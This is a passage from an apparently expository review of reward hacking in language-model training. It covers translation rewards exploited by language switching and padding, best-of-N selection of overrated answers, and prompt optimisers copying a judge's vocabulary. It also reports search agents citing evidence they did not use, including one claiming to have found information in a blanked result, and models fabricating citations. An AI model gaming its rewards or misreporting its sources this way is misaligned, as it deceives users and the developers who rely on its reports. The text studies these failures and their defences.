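Here $r_{\text{qe}}$ is the MetricX score, $r_{\text{wa}}$ is a word-alignment score between 0 and 1, and $y'$ is the translation with any segments in another language removed.

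The language check uses GlotLID, a classifier that recognises more than 1,600 languages. A response that fails gets −25, the lowest reward that a response in the right language could receive, so switching language or copying the source can no longer raise the reward.

The word-alignment score deals with missing and added content. An embedding model, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on its meaning in context, pairs source words with similar words in the translation. If it finds $a$ pairs between $m$ source words and $n$ translated words, the score simplifies to

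$$r_{\text{wa}} = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

If a ten-word sentence and its ten-word translation have nine matched word pairs, the translation scores 0.9. Adding ten invented words that match nothing lowers the score to 0.6 and reduces the reward by 6 points. Leaving out half the sentence also lowers the score, because the missing words have no match.

The word-alignment check can itself be gamed, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. A policy could earn reward by mixing source words into its translation, and GlotLID alone often failed to detect such mixtures. WALAR uses a second tool, MaskLID, to find and remove the foreign segments before it computes the word-alignment score, so copied words don't raise that score.

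### What each check contributes

The table shows LLaMAX before training and after training with each of three versions of the reward. Each pair of figures gives the averages for translation out of a set of representative languages and into them. xCOMET is another learned metric, which the researchers modified to give the minimum score to any output in the wrong language. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

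| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU (out of / into) | xCOMET (out of / into) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 / 18.8 | 65.7 / 69.5 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 / 3.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 / 13.7 | 70.8 / 73.0 |
| Full WALAR | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 / 20.9 | 70.3 / 72.4 |

The language check alone fixed the wrong-language problem but left spBLEU below its starting level, which Liu, Ouyang and colleagues attribute to over-translation. Adding the word-alignment score brought the translations close to the references in length and raised spBLEU above its starting level. They write that full WALAR scored best on both metrics, but the version without word alignment scored slightly higher on xCOMET. This may be because xCOMET, like MetricX, penalises added content too little.

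The weight on word alignment also matters. In a separate test, spBLEU rose from 12.9 with no weight to 18.3 at a weight of 5 and 19.7 at 20, then fell to 16.7 at 25. The researchers did not test word alignment without the language check, but they expected that a policy could still exploit that version by switching language, because the embedding model matches meanings across languages.

Across 1,414 language directions, WALAR raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5. Its average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which was given reference translations, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Two other models gained less, at 0.5 and 1.0 spBLEU points. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, native speakers preferred the WALAR-trained model's translation in 42% of cases and the original model's in about 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and about 10%.

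The human preferences and spBLEU scores are good evidence that translation improved. The wrong-language figures are weaker evidence because GlotLID supplied both the reward and the measurement, so text it misidentified as the target language would count as a success in both. WALAR's training also excluded target languages written without spaces, except Chinese, which the researchers split into words with a separate tool.

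### Retraining the scorer against the translator

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, updated the reward model itself. They wanted to improve Qwen2.5-7B's translations of Chinese video subtitles into English, so they trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to Qwen's. It ranked the pairs correctly 99.5% of the time. When they trained Qwen against it, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations rose and then fell. In one example, the trained Qwen translated a lukewarm remark about flexibility and then added "It's ok! It's great!", which the speaker had not said. The reward model had learned to recognise the faults in Qwen's original translations, but training produced different ones.

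RIVAL therefore alternates between training the two models. It trains the reward model to distinguish the current translator's output from GPT-4o's, with some output from earlier rounds mixed in, and then trains the translator against the updated reward model. GPT-4o's average rating of the subtitles rose from 3.13 before training to 3.26 after the first round and 3.68 after the second, but fell to 3.53 after the third.

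To make training more stable, Li and colleagues gave the reward model a second output that predicts BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. On standard Chinese–English translation data, this version improved in every round, and BLEU for Chinese to English rose from 25.6 to 33.4. The two versions used different datasets, so the comparison doesn't show that the added output prevented another decline. English-to-German translation, which the training did not cover, got slightly worse each round, falling from 27.2 to 25.3 BLEU, though ordinary fine-tuning on example translations harmed it more.

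WALAR checks only for faults that someone has already identified. If a translation has the right words but reverses who did what to whom, only MetricX can penalise it. RIVAL doesn't need a list of faults, but it can learn about an exploit only after the translator starts using it, and only if GPT-4o's translations don't share the fault. GPT-4o was also the judge, so imitating its style could have raised both the reward and the final rating.

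### Drift is different from an exploit

A policy can also change language when no scorer favours the change. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason by rewarding correct answers and a required layout. R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the reward had no language term to oppose the mixing. This is language drift rather than a language exploit, in which the scorer gives more reward to text in the wrong language, as MetricX did with English paraphrases. Adding a language term can oppose drift, but the new term is another scorer that the policy may learn to exploit.

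When training R1, DeepSeek measured the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language and added it directly to the rest of the reward. In its own comparison, DeepSeek found a "slight degradation" in performance, which it accepted because people found the reasoning more readable.

A model rewarded only for correct answers can almost entirely stop reasoning in the language of the question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in several languages and then rewarded it only for correct answers. On French questions from a mathematics benchmark, the share of reasoning steps in French fell from 79% to 3%, while accuracy rose from 25% to 34%. The policy did solve more problems, so it was not gaming the correctness reward, but a user who reads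 only French could no longer follow its reasoning.

If developers add a language term to the reward, as DeepSeek did, wrong answers can earn that term too. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes CURE-Med, a method for medical reasoning whose reward gives correctness a weight of 0.65, language 0.30 and format 0.05. A wrong answer in the right language and format would earn 0.35. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) measured the same problem in another system. While the language reward was additive, wrong answers received between 44% and 82% of the total reward. The researchers then gated the language reward so that only correct answers could earn it. The final policy answered 60.1% of questions correctly, compared with 60.5% for one trained on correctness alone.

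A policy can also exploit a detector that assigns one language to a whole response, passing its check without reasoning in that language throughout. Wang, Liu and colleagues show a response to a Thai problem in which line after line begins with a Thai fragment and continues in English and formulas. They also reproduced M-Thinker, an earlier method that uses a whole-response check. On the French questions, its 4-billion-parameter policy was correct 36.5% of the time, but only 10.1% of its responses were both correct and at least 90% in French.

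Their own method, PCS, checks the language of each line, gives the language bonus only to correct answers, and raises the required share of the target language from 10% to 95% during training. With PCS, 35.1% of responses were both correct and in French. PCS differs from M-Thinker in several ways, so the line-by-line check may not explain the whole difference in results.

Estimates of the loss in accuracy vary. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that rewards control the reasoning language reliably if the starting model already uses that language at least occasionally, but that English reasoning was still 6.6 percentage points more accurate after multilingual training. Policies trained in a single language also learned a cruder rule than intended, since on prompts in other languages they used their training language 51% of the time and the prompt's language only 35%. Prompting without training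 can reduce accuracy more. In *LANG* (2026), one prompting method raised a small model's language consistency from 23% to 85%, but its accuracy fell by 11.3%.

### A rule-based reward for reasoning in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a reason to be careful with such estimates. Their model at first appeared 17.5 points less accurate in Greek than in English, but the English questions were easier. When they varied only the reasoning language on the same questions, the difference was 1.4 points, within the noise.

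They had fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it reasoned in Greek on 98% of Greek questions. But it omitted the requested answer line on 24% of them, and when told to reason in English about a Greek question, it obeyed only 45% of the time. They used reinforcement learning to fix these faults, with a reward made entirely of fixed rules. It had five terms:

- Correctness: the final answer matches the known one.
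- Language: the reasoning is in the language of the question, or in another language if the prompt asks for it.
- Format: the response contains the requested answer line.
- Termination: the response ends within the length limit.
- Obedience: the reasoning follows an explicit instruction about language.

Two gates limit when the policy can earn these terms. The language terms require a minimum number of letters after code and formulas are removed, because a trace with only a few Greek letters could otherwise count as entirely Greek. All the behavioural terms, including language and format, require evidence of work, meaning an intermediate value that doesn't just restate the answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos deliberately avoided a length requirement here because padding would satisfy it.

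Before training, the researchers ran 28 attacks on the reward, such as hiding English in code blocks or listing many numbers in the hope of a match. While building this test suite, they found three exploits in their draft reward, one of which gave full marks to a fluent Greek passage with no calculation. These findings led them to require intermediate work.

An audit of the scoring code found an error specific to Greek, which uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals. The scorer read 114.200 as 114.2 and marked the correct answer wrong. It could also read 3,5 as 35. The first error affected only 5 of 1,100 answers in the evaluation, but if the scorer had been used as a reward, the error would have discouraged the policy from writing numbers the Greek way.

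They then trained four policies on the same data with the same random seed, changing only the reward. One policy received random rewards, because earlier work had found that random rewards can produce much of the improvement that real rewards produce in Qwen models. They could not credit the reward's design for any gain that also appeared in this control.

| Reward | Greek reasoning | Missing answer line | Obeys "reason in English" |
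| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 98.0% | 24.1% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.1% | 22.1% | 44.1% |
| Correctness, format and termination | 98.2% | 2.5% | 48.8% |
| The same, plus language | 98.0% | 5.6% | 45.9% |
| The same, plus obedience | 98.3% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

The control barely changed, so the large drop in missing answer lines is good evidence that the format reward worked. The rate of answers leaking into the reasoning also fell from 3.5% to almost zero in the three policies with real rewards, but stayed at 3.6% in the control. Obedience improved by 9 points but missed the 60% target set before training. Accuracy rose by about 3 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos do not count this as a gain, because changing only the random seed in their earlier fine-tuning had moved accuracy by up to 7.7 points.

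The policy with no language term kept reasoning in Greek, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues' policy had almost abandoned French. Kirouane and Petrocheilos limit this finding to their setup, which used 16,000 responses and updated only a small set of added weights. Since their policy didn't drift even without the language term, the experiment can't show whether the term prevents drift.

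## Which shortcuts come from search?

In work on reward models, "search" can mean that developers generate many outputs or prompts and keep the one that scores best, or that a policy uses a tool to look up web pages or documents. Searching for a high score finds errors in the scorer that ordinary use would rarely reveal. With a search tool, a policy can earn reward for looking things up and citing sources without using what it found.

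### Why more candidates can give a worse answer

A larger N gives best-of-N more good responses to choose from, but also more responses that the reward model overrates. A single overrated response is enough to outscore all the good ones.

Suppose that 30% of a policy's responses to a question are correct, and the reward model gives them 1 point. Another 68% are wrong and get 0. The last 2% are wrong but overrated by the reward model, which gives them 2. Best-of-N selects an overrated response whenever the sample contains one, which has probability $1 - 0.98^N$. It selects a correct response when the sample contains at least one correct response and no overrated ones, which has probability $0.98^N - 0.68^N$.

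| N | Average score of the selected response | Chance that it is overrated | Chance that it is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.34 | 2% | 30% |
| 16 | 1.27 | 28% | 72% |
| 64 | 1.73 | 73% | 27% |

The score keeps rising, but accuracy peaks at about 80% near N = 8, and at N = 64 it is lower than with no selection. This happens even though the reward model scores 98% of responses correctly. If it overrated one response in 1,000 instead of one in 50, best-of-64 would select an overrated response only 6% of the time. A safe value of N therefore depends on how rare the errors are, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

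Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the same rise and fall with a real reward model. They drew up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one GSM8K example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 set out its working step by step but halved the wrong number. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed that optimisation can find meaningless text that top-ranked reward models score above GPT-5's reference answers.

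Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied best-of-N for robot actions. Their scorer was a physics simulator with hand-written scoring rules, not a learned reward model, which let them add known errors and then rescore each selected action without them. Across 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the average rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty scorers and to 49.8% with the accurate one, so selection still helped on average despite the errors. Selection did harm in particular tasks, which the researchers chose because they showed the effect. In one, handing over a soda, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75, with only ten episodes at each setting.

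Another experiment used a safety filter that kept only the actions the scorer predicted to be safe. An unsafe action got through in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. No filter based on the same scorer's predictions can catch these actions, because the scorer predicted they were safe.

### Trusting the top score less

The simplest defence is a smaller N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, an algorithm that calculates the best N from a sample of responses for which developers know both the proxy reward and the true reward. Developers need to calibrate it only once, but calibration requires some trustworthy labels. An N calibrated on easy prompts may also be too high for hard ones.

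Soft best-of-N keeps N large but draws a response at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, so a higher score makes a response more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. With N = 75, Khattar and colleagues found that this raised safe completion by about 4 points when the simulated arm moved too strongly or too weakly, and by about 1 point when the simulator had the wrong object positions. The best $\beta$ differed between the errors. Refitting the weights on safety and task progress raised safe completion from 68% to 86% in one group of tasks that involved avoiding people, but on the wider set of held-out tasks it hardly helped with one error and made results worse with another.

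Yu and colleagues discount scores that are likely to be unreliable. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The network does this well for familiar responses and badly for unusual ones, so its error, $\alpha(x,y)$, measures how unusual a response is. Selection then uses

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the discount. The table gives accuracy at N = 512. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K problems, so the other two datasets also test whether the discount transfers.

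| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with discount | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Discount alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder datasets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. The discount limits the damage from a bad reward model, but it can't make that model informative. Part of the gain may come from format, since the top-ranked wrong answer in the GSM8K example left out the requested answer line, and the discount moved it down to 996th place.

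Discounting works best against rare errors like the one in the numerical example. If a policy often pads its answers, padding will look familiar, so the discount would leave a length bias in place. Disagreement among several reward models could also measure uncertainty, but it fails if they all share the bias.

### Searching over prompts

Developers can also search for a high score by rewriting a prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems in which one language model repeatedly edits another's instructions and keeps the changes that raise that model's score. One of these systems produced the prompt, described earlier, that copied its judge's vocabulary and raised the pass rate without improving precision. The optimiser wasn't given a list of the words the judge favoured, but it found them and made the agent wrap every explanation in a standard preamble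 full of them. No model's weights changed, so a policy's output can exploit a judge even when the policy isn't in training.

Tuning the judge is also a search. Wahi adjusted the prompt of a code-quality judge until its scores exactly matched those of senior engineers on 80% of a 15-directory tuning subset. With the same prompt, the judge matched the reference scores on 51.9% of the full suite of 54 directories. If its verdicts on the first 15 stayed the same, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The reference scores for those 39 came from another model calibrated to the engineers, so the difference in labels may account for some of the gap. Four rounds of rewording the judge's criteria brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

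Wahi's system now holds back some test cases from the optimiser. In its largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from memorising cases. But held-out cases would not have exposed the vocabulary trick if the same judge had graded them, because the preamble would have raised those scores too. The trick was exposed by the agent's precision, which didn't depend on how the agent worded its explanations. Developers therefore need to hold back a second evaluator as well as a second set of cases. Once they use the second evaluator's scores to choose between prompts, the optimiser is searching against that evaluator too.

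### When the policy has a search tool

A research agent answers a question by searching, reading the results and searching again. Developers usually reward it for a correct final answer and correctly formatted tool calls, but it can meet both conditions without basing its reasoning on what the tools return. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. It's harder to spot than the misuse of a calculator, where a wrong result is visible, because a search agent may already know the answer or may write plausible reasoning next to a citation that played no part in it.

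The researchers look for two signs. One is that an agent relies on the same tool whatever the question. When they retrained an agent called DeepResearcher with a wider set of tools, it sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads full pages. This is weak evidence alone, because search snippets can answer many questions.

The other sign is reasoning that stays the same when the evidence changes. When Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content", DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next step. The researchers describe this behaviour as consistent across questions, but they give only one example and no rate.

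### How Proof-of-Use rewards evidence

Proof-of-Use assigns an ID to every page or paragraph that a tool returns. After each result, the agent has to state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the IDs it is relying on before it reasons further.

A citation reward checks the form of these statements. A step earns +1 if its tags are valid, the cited IDs exist, and the agent cites something if and only if it has called the result helpful. Otherwise the step earns −1. This penalises invented sources, but citing an irrelevant page earns as much as citing the right one.

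The evidence-sensitivity reward tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the text. Let $q$ be the probability the agent assigns to "helpful", and $q'$ the probability after the training code has altered the evidence. If the agent called the result helpful, the code replaces the cited text with something off-topic, and the reward is $q - q'$. If the agent called it unhelpful, the code inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the reward is $q' - q$. An agent whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the code replaces its cited text earns 0.7, while one that calls everything helpful earns nothing. In the main experiments, the code tests one step per attempt. The test covers only the verdict, so an agent could learn to judge relevance accurately and still answer from memory.

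To address that gap, a third reward uses an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, to rate from 0 to 1 how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. An answer with no valid citation gets 0. This removes the reward for unsupported answers from memory. But an agent that remembers an answer and then finds a page that agrees with it would still get full marks.

Correct answers are rare early in training, so Proof-of-Use starts by rewarding support and shifts towards correctness:

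$$R_a = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar{c})\big)$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is a running average of correctness, $\tau$ is the level at which the two rewards have equal weight, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the weight shifts. The final reward is the average of the citation reward, the sensitivity reward and $R_a$, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. One drawback is that the support check has the least weight late in training, when the policy is most capable.

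### What the experiments found

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on example searches written by GPT-5, then trained it with GRPO on two datasets of multi-step questions. They tested it on 3,197 questions from those two datasets and five others. The table shows an LLM judge's rating and F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, each as a simple average over the seven datasets.

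| Agent | LLM judge | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepResearcher | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepResearcher, wider set of tools | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| Proof-of-Use, fine-tuning only | 41.9 | 35.5 |
| Proof-of-Use, full training | 67.4 | 57.2 |

The new rewards clearly helped. Extra tools alone made DeepResearcher slightly worse, and copying GPT-5's searches was not enough. The gain in F1 is smaller than the gain in the LLM judge's ratings but more trustworthy, because those ratings were also part of the reward. At least one baseline beat the agent on F1 on three of the seven datasets, although Ma and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed the baselines.

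On biomedical questions from BioASQ, adding an irrelevant tool also lowered Proof-of-Use's score less than DeepResearcher's. Proof-of-Use's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

The ablations appear as training curves, not final scores. Without the answer-support reward, training became unstable and often collapsed. With a fixed mix of support and correctness, training was slower and levelled off lower than with the adaptive mix. Testing two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result.

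These benchmarks measure correct answers, which an agent can also give from memory, so they are indirect evidence that it used its sources. A direct test would change a fact in the documents and record whether the final answer changed with it.

### Later rewards for searching and citing

A reward for searching can teach an agent to search too much. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent earned reward for making the tool calls a question needed and received no penalty for making others. It made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of episodes it used up its budget without answering. Adding a precision term, which lowers the reward when the agent makes needless calls, cut this to about 3.1 calls per question, and the agent then always answered.

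Agents can also cite too many documents. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls citing every retrieved document "citation hacking" and penalizes irrelevant citations. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes unnecessary searches only when the answer is correct, so an agent can't increase its reward for a wrong answer by searching less.

A reward that counts citations without checking them might encourage a policy to invent some. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 open models on 900 questions. Some were base models and some had further training, such as preference tuning. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 points more in the further-trained models than in the base models. A simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations scored the further-trained models' responses higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But Naboulsi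 had predicted before the experiment that fabrication would be concentrated where it was most tempting, and it was not. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results. Proving that the reward causes fabrication would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) check the content of citations more closely than Proof-of-Use does. They split each question into about ten single facts. A fact counts only if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported facts. They use at most 20 cited pages to compute the reward and give it only to correct answers.

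On a set of questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, training a 30-billion-parameter agent with a reward for correct answers alone lowered the number of supported facts per question from 6.2 to 5.3. Training with the new reward raised it to 6.6. This count comes from the same checks as the reward, so accuracy is the better test. For a 4-billion-parameter agent, accuracy on BrowseComp was 14.7% with the correctness reward alone and 17.5% with the new one. Without the connection check, accuracy fell to 15.1% because the agent learned to find things that fitted one fact but had nothing to do with the answer. When wrong answers could also earn the evidence reward, accuracy was 13.3%, lower than before reinforcement learning.

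Finding evidence and using it are separate skills. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave credit to each search query that found new evidence and none for finding the same evidence again. The share of the required evidence that their agent found rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, and average F1 on separate benchmarks rose from 51.25 to 54.34. But on questions where both agents had found the same amount of evidence, the new agent's answers were not consistently better, so its gains seem to come mostly from better searching.

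### Which defences work for which kind of search

Limiting N directly reduces the chance of selecting an overrated response. A limit on tool calls is less effective because it prevents wasteful calls, but an agent allowed three calls can still ignore all three results and pretend to have used them. Discounting unusual responses is also unlikely to catch tool-call hacking, since a correct answer that cites a result the agent didn't use looks normal.

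Checking the evidence is the most direct defence when an agent has a search tool. It works less well against best-of-N sampling, because an LLM judge that checks citations is then just another scorer, and a large enough sample may include a response that it wrongly scores highly.

A second evaluator helps in both cases if it stays out of training and selection. A fixed answer key or expert review can fill this role for best-of-N, and the test with altered documents can do so for a research agent's final answer. Proof-of-Use already rewards the agent for noticing off-topic text, so the test should use changes the agent has not seen in training, such as a different date in an otherwise genuine page.

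## Why does closing one shortcut push a policy towards another?

A reward model usually rewards several shortcuts at once, so a fix for one leaves the policy with others to exploit. In the earlier examples, a length penalty shortened responses but the policy used more exclamation marks, and a language check stopped a translation model from switching languages but the model still added content to its translations. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern bias substitution, in which a fix reduces the policy's use of one shortcut, its use of another changes, and the true reward stays level or falls.

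This is possible because shortcuts tend to occur together, as hedging and length do, and because many of them carry some information about quality.

### A worked example with two shortcuts

Suppose two numbers describe each response, its length and the confidence it expresses, both measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average. Suppose also that these features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution across the reference model's responses, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how they vary together, and that the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $\mathbf{w}$.

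With a Gaussian reference model and a linear reward, the formula for the best policy given earlier moves the average response and leaves the spread unchanged:

$$\text{shift in average features} = \frac{\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}{\beta}$$

Suppose length and confidence each have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.5, so longer responses tend to express less confidence. Suppose also that the reward gives a weight of 0.6 to length and 0.4 to confidence, and that $\beta = 1$. The average length then shifts by 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4, and the average confidence by 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.1. The table shows what happens when a developer changes the weights.

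| Length weight | Confidence weight | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the reward for length makes confidence rise four times as much, although the reward for confidence is the same. The reward for length had limited the rise in confidence because longer responses tended to be less confident. A length penalty that is too strong, as in the third row, rewards brevity and raises confidence further.

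The total amount of optimisation pressure is not fixed, although researchers often describe it as moving from one shortcut to another. In the example, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model falls from 0.14 to 0.08 when the length weight is set to zero. The policy changes less overall, but a larger share of the change is in confidence.

The effect of the fix also depends on the sign of the covariance. If length and confidence had a covariance of +0.5, removing the length weight would reduce the shift in confidence from 0.7 to 0.4, so the fix would weaken both shortcuts. If the covariance were zero, confidence would shift by 0.4 with or without the fix.

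Removing both weights stops both shifts, but it doesn't protect against a shortcut that nobody measured. Suppose the reward also gives a weight of 0.3 to flattery, which is unrelated to length but has a covariance of 0.5 with confidence. With the other two weights at zero, flattery still rises by 0.3, and confidence rises by 0.15 even though its own weight is zero. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers who correct several biases to claim only that they found "no substitution within the measured panel".

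Real reward models are not linear and real responses are not Gaussian, so these numbers can't predict the size of an effect. They do show that substitution needs no unusual behaviour from the policy, which simply maximises its reward in every row.

### How a fix can turn out

To include the true reward in the example, we can add a third feature, quality, which is all the designers want and which the reward model also rewards. Removing the length weight of 0.6 changes the average of every other feature by −0.6 times its covariance with length. Average quality therefore falls by 0.18 if longer responses tend to be better (a covariance of 0.3) and rises by 0.18 if they tend to be worse (a covariance of −0.3).

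Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the policy trained on the original one. They check whether the true reward rose or fell, and whether the policy uses any shortcut that the fix did not target more or less than before. The table applies their categories to the example.

| Outcome | Length–confidence covariance | Length–quality covariance | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
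| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Neutral substitution | −0.5 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.18 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has the same reward model and the same fix, and only the reference model's behaviour differs. A length fix that works with one reference model can therefore do harm with another, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish these outcomes.

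When training improves the quality of a policy's outputs but also makes the policy more overconfident, the result is easy to mistake for a full success because the improvement is real. Unless someone measures the extra confidence, it goes unnoticed, and the next round of training starts from a more overconfident policy.

Overcorrection may happen because the penalty is too large, in which case a smaller one would help, or because the feature carries real information about quality, in which case any penalty on it does some harm. Developers can find out which by testing different fractions of the correction and checking whether any of them gives a higher true reward than no correction.

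"No effect" refers only to quality and the other shortcuts. In the last row of the table, average length still falls by 0.6.

The researchers add a category for fixes whose outcome depends on the audit set, the responses that a developer uses to estimate how strongly the reward model favours a feature. In one of their simulations, the reward includes the square of length, so it is lowest for moderately short responses and higher for both shorter and longer ones. In an audit set of typical responses, the reward increases with length, so the fix subtracts that increase, and the true reward falls by 0.10. In an audit set of much shorter responses, the reward decreases with length, so the same procedure adds a bonus for length, and the true reward rises by 0.14. A similar problem could arise if one developer estimates a length bias from human judgements and another estimates it from an LLM judge's.

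Substitution is defined as any change in an untargeted shortcut, including a decrease, which is broader than the name suggests. In the simulation that Lamparth and colleagues use to illustrate harmful substitution, the second shortcut became less common (down 0.16) and the true reward fell by 0.09, a result most people would call overcorrection. Developers who use these categories should therefore report which way each shortcut moved as well as the label.

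### A length penalty during GRPO training

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length penalty on a real language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, $\lambda$ = 0, 4 and 8.

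Confidence was measured on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For each question, the policy gave a short answer and the probability that the answer was right. Another language model checked the answers against the known ones. The table gives two measures of how well the stated probabilities matched the results. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

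| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers changed to wrong ones after a challenge | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

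The penalty shortened responses as intended, from 204 tokens to 170, but TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The policy's confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, where the policy only had to choose a letter, did not change significantly, so a developer who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have concluded that the fix worked.

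The runs with no penalty show that the penalty caused these changes. Those policies had the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, but their accuracy, confidence and calibration barely changed during training, so training against this reward model was not enough on its own to make a policy overconfident.

The controls don't show how the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because confidence, an untargeted shortcut, became stronger and the true reward fell. However, the 19-point growth in the gap between average confidence and accuracy came mostly from lower accuracy (15 points), with only 4 points from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward for sounding confident drove the change, but they suggest doing so by measuring how the reward depends on stated confidence among responses of equal length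 to the same prompt.

The penalty at $\lambda = 8$ also overcorrected for a bias towards length, making responses 22 tokens shorter than before training, which resembles the third row of the worked example. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by 12 tokens, and $\lambda = 4$ brought them back to about their original length. At $\lambda = 4$, accuracy fell by 4 points and confidence rose by 2, and the researchers describe these shifts as at or near the limit of statistical significance. A milder penalty might have done little damage, but four runs per setting are too few to tell. Even at $\lambda = 8$, where the harm was clear, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy ran from 0.29 to 0.52.

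The researchers also did not count how often the policies declined to answer, which would lower measured accuracy too. They think this is unlikely to explain the result, and the rise in stated confidence is some evidence for that, but a direct count would settle the question. The experiment used only one policy model, one reward model and one dataset.

### Why confidence, and what else could have changed

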